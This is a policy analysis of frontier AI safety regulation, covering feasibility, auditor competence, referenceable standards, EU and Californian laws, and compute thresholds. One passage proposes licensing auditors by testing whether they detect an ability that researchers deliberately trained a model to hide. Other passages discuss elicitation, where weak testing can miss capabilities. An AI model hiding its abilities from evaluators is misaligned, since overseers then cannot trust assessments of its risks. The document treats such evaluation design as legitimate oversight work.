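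Like METR's counts, the scores cover only what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leaders in capability. For example, G42, an Emirati company, has the top score for external audits, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Companies outside the five may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The composite can also be too low, since companies may do more in private than they publish.

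METR's comparison of the same twelve companies' policies records only whether each policy includes a given element. As of December 2025, eleven policies covered the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Counts like these can make a practice look more established than it is. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the companies zero for internal audit. Both results can be correct, because "accountability" covers almost any kind of oversight. Before relying on the claim that every company already follows a practice, a legislator should check that they all do the specific thing her bill would require.

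### Safeguards that one company cannot afford alone

Anthropic was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without that pledge. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

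The executive argues that a safeguard may be infeasible for one company acting alone but feasible if every company adopts it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer $100 million, and that a developer that adopts it alone also loses $300 million in sales to faster rivals. If the developer can survive a loss of at most $250 million, it cannot afford to adopt the safeguard alone. If a law binds its rivals too, it loses only the $100 million. Surveying companies about what they can afford today would therefore make the safeguard look infeasible, even though they could afford it under the law.

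OSHA assesses economic feasibility by considering what would happen to a whole industry if every employer had to comply. Companies that all face the same cost can often pass part of it on to their customers.

But the argument does not apply to every safeguard. If nobody knows how to build one, a law binding everyone will not by itself make it possible. If a safeguard is cheap, a company can adopt it whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects this difference by separating what the company plans to do regardless of others, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

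Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all of its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet do so itself. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

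Anthropic's removal of the pledge is weak evidence that keeping it would have been impossible. The company has an interest in keeping its options open, and it says in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The pledge was also never as firm as many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

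Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This suggests that a pause by one company would be ineffective, but the company might still be able to afford one, especially if it lasted two weeks rather than a year. Both ineffectiveness and unaffordability are reasons for rules that bind everyone, but legislators should not treat evidence that a pause would be ineffective as proof that a company could not afford it.

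The invented example changes if some of the rivals are foreign companies that the law does not bind. If those companies would take a third of the $300 million in lost sales, each covered developer loses $200 million in total, which it can survive. If they would take two thirds, each loses $300 million in total, which it cannot survive. The law makes the safeguard affordable only if the foreign companies would take no more than half of the lost sales.

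Real legislators do not know this share, and there is little evidence about how careful the uncovered rivals are. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework and had not signed the voluntary commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six companies that did sign, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had not published a framework either. The lack of a published framework does not establish how thoroughly a company tests its models. A government can extend its law to foreign companies that sell in its market, which protects domestic developers from being undercut at home but not abroad.

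Foreign competition is therefore a serious objection to long mandatory pauses, but not to a $2 million evaluation, which would hardly affect a large developer's competitive position even if no foreign rival ran one. For costlier safeguards, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Who controls the evidence

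Developers know what a safeguard costs and how long it takes to build, but those who want to avoid a new duty have a reason to exaggerate both. OSHA's experience suggests that this is a serious problem. The agency gathers its evidence mainly from visits to worksites and surveys of industry. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* concludes that the limits of this evidence make it hard for the agency to require more than common practice can achieve, even though the courts allow it to. The Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise the US Congress, similarly found in 1995 that judging the potential of leading-edge technology was one of the main weaknesses in OSHA's analyses.

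Much of the public evidence on frontier AI consists of documents that the developers write and can rewrite. In February 2025, xAI promised in its framework that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the example in one of its thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024, with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues, who documented both changes, could not tell whether the companies had learned something or weakened their commitments. There is no sign that either company was trying to influence legislators. But if lawmakers judge feasibility by published commitments, a company can reduce its future obligations by promising less now.

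One reply is that this works only if every developer keeps quiet. Once one of them commits to a practice, its rivals have to explain why they cannot do the same. This reply is good when a company can prove that it has carried out the practice, but much weaker when the company has only mentioned it in a policy. A regulator can also look to other industries for evidence about audits and board oversight, though not about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

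The burden of proof on feasibility should fall on whoever holds the evidence. Before an American workplace rule takes effect, OSHA has to show only a reasonable possibility that typical companies can comply. Courts then presume that the rule is feasible, and an employer that claims otherwise must prove it. An AI law could likewise require an evaluation by a fixed date and grant a temporary exemption to any developer that opens its records and shows that it cannot comply. Developers would then have a reason to reveal costs that they might otherwise exaggerate or hide. The regulator would have to refuse exemptions to companies that had made no serious effort to comply.

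Under this approach, regulators will sometimes misjudge feasibility and will need a way to correct their mistakes. Waiting until they are sure has drawbacks too. The silica limit that OSHA adopted in 2016, and successfully defended in court the next year, replaced one that had been in force since 1971.

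## Who has the skill to meet a requirement and to check it?

When W3C assigned its web accessibility criteria to levels, it considered whether the people who create content could learn to meet each one in a week or less. A week is a sensible limit for the web, because millions of people write pages and most do something else for a living. Frontier developers are few and can hire specialists, so an AI standard should consider whether every covered company can assemble a competent team by the deadline, through hiring, training or contracting, rather than how long one employee would take to learn a subject such as virology.

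W3C's factor also covers only the people who must comply. But a duty on frontier developers also needs skilled assessors to check the work and a skilled regulator to decide what to do about the result. Assessors who lack skill will approve bad work. A regulator that can't understand the assessor's report will have to trust whoever explains it, and that may well be the developer.

### Four duties compared

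| Duty | Developer needs | Assessor needs | Regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff who can describe the company's practices | Someone who can compare the document with a list of required topics | Knowledge of the law |
| Run a public benchmark | An engineer who can run the test software | An engineer who can repeat the run and notice odd settings | Someone who knows what a score means |
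| Draw out a model's full capability in a specialist field | Machine learning engineers working with experts in, say, virology or network attacks | A team at least as good, since it must notice what the developer failed to try | Someone who can tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Judge whether safeguards suffice | Experts on attackers, security and the model who can combine their evidence | The same range of experts | Someone who can decide how much remaining risk to accept |

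Almost anyone can check that a framework exists, but judging whether it is any good takes experience of risk management.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a published scoring method. It is probably the only one of the four tests that a competent software engineer could learn to run in about a week. Detecting that the questions were in a model's training data takes more experience.

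Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capability, is hard to check because a model can fail a test for different reasons. A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too few attempts. An unskilled assessor can confirm that the test took place but cannot tell whether it was done well, so a developer that wants a reassuring result could get one by assigning its weaker testers.

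For the last duty, a lack of knowledge may be a bigger problem than a lack of trained people, as the low scores for risk analysis in published frameworks suggest. Courses can teach only methods that someone has already worked out.

### The supply of assessors

California does not yet register AI auditors, so it has no official count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), quotes a letter from four trade associations that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The associations represent companies that might have to pay for audits, and they were writing about AI auditing in general, which includes audits of much simpler systems than frontier models.

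People who want more audits also think the supply has to grow fast. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the most urgent challenges, along with keeping quality high during that growth. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain from greater demand for audits. Still, the two camps want opposite things from legislators, so their agreement that the field is immature carries some weight.

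A shortage of qualified testers matters more when a law covers more companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that qualified third parties test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. A hypothetical law might cover eight developers that each release four models a year. If testing one model in one area takes five specialists three weeks, the 32 models would require 480 specialist-weeks per area. At forty working weeks a year, that is 12 full-time people per area, or 48 in total. A law covering 200 developers that release models at the same rate would require 1,200 people.

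Even the smaller number of specialists could be hard to find. Releases also cluster. If five developers launched models in the same month, they could need 25 specialists in each area at once. But the calculation suggests that a law limited to the largest developers would require dozens of specialists, or perhaps a few hundred, which is much more manageable than training an entire profession.

AI tools might also let the available assessors do more. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly. Software already does most of the work of running a benchmark. In elicitation, a tool could try thousands of prompts while a specialist concentrates on the answers, though she would still have to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.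 These uses suggest that AI could help, but they do not show that it has increased the number of competent assessors. A comparison of how many planted faults assessors find with and without such tools would be better evidence.

### How the rules define competence

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California Senate, but it does not require developers to hire such an organisation.

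The law leaves the details of competence to the state's Government Operations Agency. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether they have "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are independent. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's status, for example when its conduct casts reasonable doubt on its competence. The statutory deadline for all this is 1 January 2028, but California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought it forward to 1 May 2027.

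The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, objected that "sufficient" expertise is too vague. It noted that the bill requires no minimum experience, record of comparable work, accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods. This is a fair description of the statute, although the agency could include all four in its criteria. The agency should be careful with the first two, because the field has so little paid work that a strict experience rule might admit only a handful of existing organisations and exclude the newcomers that the state needs.

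The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must disclose any certifications they hold and the standards they apply, but they do not have to pass an examination. The people assigned to each audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" it requires, including any specialised expertise. Judging the team as a whole suits frontier AI because few people understand all three of virology, computer security and machine learning. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to fill gaps in their expertise.

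An auditor that breaks this rule can lose its registration, after a warning and a chance to correct the breach. The executive order moved the opening of the registry from the start of 2029 to 1 December 2027, but auditors can still do this work without registering until 1 January 2029.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to meet its standards of competence and independence if they follow their own profession's rules, which also require competence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The law defines an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and accountants have long experience of checking internal controls. They are well placed to find out whether a developer followed its own testing procedure. Few could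 judge whether a virology test was any good, and the accountancy board would have to decide whether a firm should have brought in someone who could.

The law also bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the developer being audited and had material responsibility for the matter under audit. This protects independence, but it temporarily excludes some of the people who know the developer's systems best.

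Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, would make large frontier developers hire an auditor every year. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of professional rules, but frontier AI safety has nothing comparable yet. The bill also requires each audit report to describe its methods, list the personnel and carry the lead auditor's signature. These details would help an expert reader judge whether the team was competent, but they do not set a minimum qualification.

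The Business Software Alliance would prefer California to rely on international accreditation. The closest existing standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which covers bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes through which a company governs its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It therefore addresses a different skill from elicitation. A certifier may be competent to confirm that a developer has a process for testing models but unable to tell whether a particular test was thorough.

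A proposal from November 2026 would go further than either Californian law. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends mandatory standards for large developers. It also recommends licensed verifiers, who would turn the standards into testing procedures and carry out continuing assessments. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reported. The recommendations are not binding, but Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed before he left office. A discussion draft in the US Congress would create federal licences for verifiers, which could also be suspended or revoked.

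### Can the regulator judge the experts?

Officials who license verifiers must recognise expertise that they may not have themselves. An earlier version of SB 813 gave this job to a seven-member commission, which would also have set minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate standards for every use of AI, from healthcare to transport. That objection would be weaker against a commission that dealt only with frontier models. Legislators removed the commission in August 2026, and the Government Operations Agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups give the agency access to people with the right knowledge, but some of them work for companies that the verifiers may assess.

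Building expertise inside the government costs money. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If 100 auditors split a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford but a small nonprofit might not.

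A regulator can judge prospective auditors without matching their knowledge by giving them a problem whose answer it already knows. For example, researchers could train a model to hide a particular ability, and the regulator could license only the teams that discover it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialist endorsements, so that a team could prove its competence in cybersecurity without claiming any in biology. They also want a nonprofit to oversee auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation.

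The government would still need its own experts if it licensed verifiers. Under the November proposal, officials could order a model shut down immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to assess that evidence quickly, quite possibly while the developer disputed it.

### Should a shortage keep a duty optional?

If a legislature makes a requirement mandatory before enough people can check compliance, unqualified firms will probably enter the market. Their certificates could be worse than none because customers and officials may rely on them. Mandatory checks could also draw specialists away from developers' own safety teams. The Business Software Alliance argues that California should decide where independent verification is necessary before it regulates the organisations that might provide it.

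On the other hand, few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits in California had been the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them. If legislators wait for qualified auditors and auditors wait for customers, the shortage can last indefinitely. A duty with a fixed starting date gives universities, companies and nonprofits a reason to prepare. Assessors also need practice, and a voluntary system may give them little experience of the deeper assessments a law would require. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

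Developers and evaluators have to get enough notice to build the skill a requirement calls for. Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of enactment. Six months is long enough to contract with an existing organisation but hardly long enough to build a new one, so Anthropic also recommends setting standards for evaluators and funding new ones. The postponed deadline for accessible government websites showed that notice alone is not enough.

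On balance, a shortage of trained people is a better reason to delay a requirement, or to apply it only to the largest developers at first, than to leave it optional. A few dozen specialists could start a narrow programme of elicitation tests and train others before the law covered more companies. But if no method exists, a deadline does not guarantee that researchers will find one. A legislature could require developers to explain in writing now why they believe their safeguards are sufficient, but it should not make them pass an assessor's test of sufficiency until assessors broadly agree on how to conduct it.

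## Can a law or an auditor refer to the requirement precisely?

If a requirement has more than one possible meaning, two equally skilled assessors can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a developer has complied. Such a requirement is not "referenceable", a label that combines several properties lawyers and standards bodies usually discuss separately. A referenceable requirement needs a stable name and version, and testable wording. The law or contract that cites it must specify whether it means a fixed edition or the latest one. If the law makes the requirement mandatory, people should also be able to read it for free and have good reason to trust the process that produced it.

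### Names, versions and editions

OWASP gives every requirement in its AI security standard, AISVS, an identifier made up of chapter, section and requirement numbers. The rule on rotating AI agents' credentials, for example, is C9.4.3. Because these numbers may change between versions, OWASP recommends putting the version first, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. It treats an identifier without a version as a reference to the latest text, and warns that this becomes a problem as the standard grows.

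A hospital's contract might require a supplier to meet "AISVS C9.4.3", the rule on credentials. If OWASP later inserts a new requirement at the start of that section, the credentials rule becomes C9.4.4, and the contract imposes a duty that neither party discussed. Including the version number in the contract would preserve its meaning, and the parties could still look up the old wording because OWASP locks each version after release.

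Developers' safety frameworks cause a similar problem. xAI and Google DeepMind have reworded commitments in theirs, so the meaning of a contract requiring either company to follow "its safety framework" would have changed too. A customer relying on a particular commitment should cite the framework by date and keep a copy.

A reference to a fixed edition of a standard is predictable but goes out of date. When the US Department of Justice told state and local governments in April 2024 to follow version 2.1 of the web accessibility guidelines, W3C had already published version 2.2. A reference to "the latest version" avoids this, but it lets a private body change what the law requires without a legislative vote. Courts in some American states regard that as an unconstitutional transfer of lawmaking power.

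### Wording that two assessors would read alike

A precise identifier does not make the requirement precise. C9.4.3 requires companies to change their agents' credentials on a defined schedule but sets no maximum interval, so a company that changed them once every ten years would technically comply. OWASP could have written "every 90 days", though a sensible interval probably depends on what the agent can access.

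The European Commission uses a checklist to review standards meant to support EU law. Under this checklist, the wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible so that compliance can be objectively verified. Both criteria are hard for capability evaluations to meet.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes one choice that a loosely worded test leaves open. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so if the model refuses a task during a capability test, the testers cannot be sure whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which may overstate the model's abilities but makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous one. This choice is defensible, but another developer could choose differently.

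How testers count refusals can decide whether a rule applies. A law might require extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 50 percent of attempts at a set of cyber tasks. In 100 attempts, a model might succeed 40 times, fail 30 times and refuse 30 times. Its score is 70 percent if refusals count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures, and about 57 percent if testers leave them out. The law would require the safeguards under the first and third methods but not the second.

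Even the 57 percent is uncertain, because it comes from only 70 attempts. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so a second laboratory that repeated the test correctly could easily get a result below 50. Bisconti and Galisai argue that AI standards should define reproducibility as a stable measurement under controlled variation rather than as identical outputs, and that laboratories should report confidence intervals and how much results vary between runs. A legislature would still have to decide whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval.

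### How the EU turns a standard into a legal reference

The EU's AI Act describes many of its duties as results to achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the recognised European standards bodies. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
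2. A technical committee drafts the standard. Seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as observers, and they advise on the law but do not draft.
3. The drafters add an annex that matches clauses of the standard to provisions of the law.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard meets the legal requirements. It has often used outside consultants for this, but it chose to rely on its own staff for the AI Act.
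5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the matching provisions.

The European Parliament or a member state can object after publication, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The annex determines how much legal protection a company gets from following the standard. One example is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to ensure that its AI systems comply with the law. A table in its annex matches clause 9.5 to the Act's duty to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The clause on risk management counts only if the company also has a risk management system that complies with a separate article of the Act. The table marks the provision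 that lets companies scale their procedures to their size as "Not covered". It omits clause 7.2, on staff competence, so under this draft a company would gain no presumption of conformity from meeting that clause.

Someone who claims to "follow the harmonised standard" should be able to name the clauses they follow and the legal provisions those clauses support. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

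CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was more than three years after the Commission's first request, long enough for frontier developers to release several generations of models. EU legislators acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards, along with late arrangements in the member states, had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

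The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, but found that it differed fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and its overall objective. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect harm to people. ISO/IEC 42001 was therefore unsuitable for this law, even though it has a stable name, a date and a wide readership, and citing an existing standard would have been quicker.

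### Who can read the text

Standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling documents. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 for its edition of the draft of EN 18286. That price is trivial for a frontier developer but might matter to a journalist or a small charity, particularly since the draft refers readers to several companion standards. AISVS is free to read and copy.

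On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The Commission had refused requests for the standards from two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal refers to it, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Anyone can comment on a draft during public consultation, but on the Commission's reading, the right to see EN 18286 began only after its drafters had settled the wording.

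American federal agencies can make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. The agency identifies the edition and asks the Director of the Federal Register for approval. If the Director approves, the law treats the standard as though the government had printed it in full. Later editions are not included unless the agency repeats the process. The text must be "reasonably available to the class of persons affected", and the agency must explain in its rule how to obtain it.

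A standard can count as "reasonably available" even if people must buy it or visit an office to read it, because the Office of the Federal Register declined in 2014 to require free access. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit made access easier by holding that Public.Resource.Org could post incorporated standards online for non-commercial purposes without infringing copyright.

The American condition depends on who counts as affected. For a standard on industrial valves, the affected parties are arguably the companies that make and use the valves, and they can afford a copy. But a frontier model that helps someone attack a hospital's network affects patients who have never dealt with the developer. This is a strong argument for making any standard behind a frontier AI law free to everyone.

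### Who writes the text

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission answered that it did not know either. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

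The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure does not settle the dispute, because an independent consultant may have AI companies as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Even so, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more open.

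The Commission is right that a committee needs people who understand the technology, and many of them work in industry. This conflict of interest would be worse for a frontier model standard because only a handful of companies train such models. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would at least show readers which companies had people on the committee when it weakened a requirement, though the conflict would remain.

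### What a frontier AI law could cite today

Several AI standards are ready for a law or contract to cite, though they cover a limited range of subjects:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Published, with a reference in the Official Journal | Quality management for high-risk AI systems |
| prEN 18228, prEN 18229 and prEN 18282 | Drafts as of October 2025 | Risk management, trustworthiness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems |
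| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Published, but unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty, according to the Commission | AI management systems |
| EN 304 223 | Published | Security of AI models and systems |
| AISVS 1.0 | Published | Security of AI applications |

None of these appears to set out how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or what result should trigger extra safeguards. "High-risk" in the AI Act refers to uses of AI, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A frontier developer that sells a hiring tool might need EN 18286 for that product, but the standard was not designed to assess the dangers of the underlying model.

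Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards only for high-risk systems, and no harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to exist yet. In the meantime, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so it may have to judge a developer's tests without a standard to compare them with.

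### Auditing a company against its own policy

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it does not name a standard they must follow. A developer could list the clauses it has adopted and the dates of the editions, or it could write only that it monitors relevant standards and draws on them where appropriate, which would give an auditor almost nothing to check.

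SB 53 also makes these developers comply with the frameworks they publish, so an auditor can hold a company to specific promises even though no outside standard exists. But this rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises 200 hours of expert testing and does only 150 has broken the law, while an auditor will struggle to prove a violation by one that promises "appropriate testing" and does 20 hours. A developer can also revise its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

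Auditing companies against their own policies is still worthwhile. It can expose a company that privately breaks its public promises, and a developer may know better than a legislator which safeguards suit its model. But such an audit cannot establish that the policy was adequate, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also use applicable regulations and industry best practices. These do not yet give auditors much to assess frontier models against.

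A law could discourage vagueness without prescribing the safeguards. It could require every framework to state which tests the developer runs, how many hours they take, what result would stop a release and who makes that decision. Each developer would choose its own answers, but leaving one blank or writing "as appropriate" would be a violation. Martino Lena proposes a similar approach for Europe, in which the regulator would control a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make judgement calls. Developers would have to place their decisions on the list, which would let the regulator compare companies and notice outliers. Under either approach, a developer could still set itself an easy target, but it would have to do so openly.

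### What is lost when a duty becomes precise

Consider the duty to "sufficiently minimise the risk that the model helps someone attack a computer network". Reasonable people could argue endlessly about "sufficiently". A drafter might replace it with this invented rule:

*Before release, the developer shall give five security specialists who did not build the model's safeguards a total of 200 hours to obtain the model's help with the 40 tasks in Task Set A, version 1.0. The developer shall not release the model if the specialists obtain working help with more than two tasks under Scoring Guide A, version 1.0.*

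An assessor could check the specialists' backgrounds, hours and results. The rule also makes explicit how much help the public should tolerate, a decision that the word "sufficiently" concealed. Choosing two tasks out of forty is a political judgement as well as a technical one, and legislators can now debate it.

The new rule also covers much less than the old one. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability that is not among the forty tasks, the rule still allows it to release the model. The rule also prevents release to a small group of vetted customers, even though that might be safe. And once attackers change their methods, a model can pass a test that no longer has much to do with the threat.

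Publishing the forty tasks as part of the law would let a developer train its model to refuse those tasks and little else. The regulator could instead publish the rule, the scoring guide and a description of the task set, but keep the tasks confidential. Version numbers would still show which set applied. The public would then have to take the word of the regulator, or of independent reviewers with access, that the hidden tasks were sensible.

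A broad principle avoids these gaps because it covers dangers that nobody thought of when the law was written. But somebody has to decide what the principle means, and at present that is usually the developer. Martino Lena argues that a company can meet the requirements of the EU's code of practice while disclosing little, because the company decides what counts as relevant. Precise rules give developers less discretion, but companies and auditors may then do only what the rules list. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is preventing audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise".

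A regulator can make some principles precise without losing much of their meaning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns one of the code's measures into a detailed checklist. The measure tells companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The checklist is based on the code's wording and purpose and on the practices of other safety-critical industries. An assessor can ask a company who holds each responsibility and check whether the answer is clear. No similar checklist could yet establish that a model's remaining risk is low enough.

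For that harder kind of duty, a legislature should keep the broad principle and add a precise test as a minimum. Developers will object that they could pass the test and still be in breach. One possible compromise is to follow the EU's presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of evidence without removing the underlying obligation. A developer that passed the test would be presumed to comply unless the regulator had evidence of a specific danger. That evidence might be in the developer's own records, so the law should require the company to keep them and let the regulator see them.

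## What must frontier developers already do, and which of them are covered?

Four laws set safety duties for the companies that train the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Politicians in California, Australia, Britain and the US Congress are considering further rules. A company that falls below a law's threshold has no duties under that law, however dangerous its model.

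### Thresholds based on computing power

All four laws set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU has two thresholds, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations have some basic duties. The EU adds safety duties above 10²⁵ operations, where it considers that a model may pose "systemic risk". California and New York each have a single compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois closely follows their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

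The EU's higher threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ in the three state laws. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train therefore has the full set of safety duties in Europe and none under the state laws. The EU threshold also covers models that are now far behind the best. CSET lists GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, among the models above it, along with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

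Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, which leaves time to prepare. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) therefore covers companies as soon as they start training a model, if they intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

But compute measures what goes into a model, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and that a company trains a dangerous model today with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In two years, a rival could match it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the state laws. In five years, a rival would need only about 6 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's higher threshold. Cheaper chips will also let more companies cross the same thresholds with models that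 are no longer remarkable.

The EU has a partial remedy because its 10²⁵ compute threshold is only a presumption. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses none. SB 53 gives no official that discretion, but it requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

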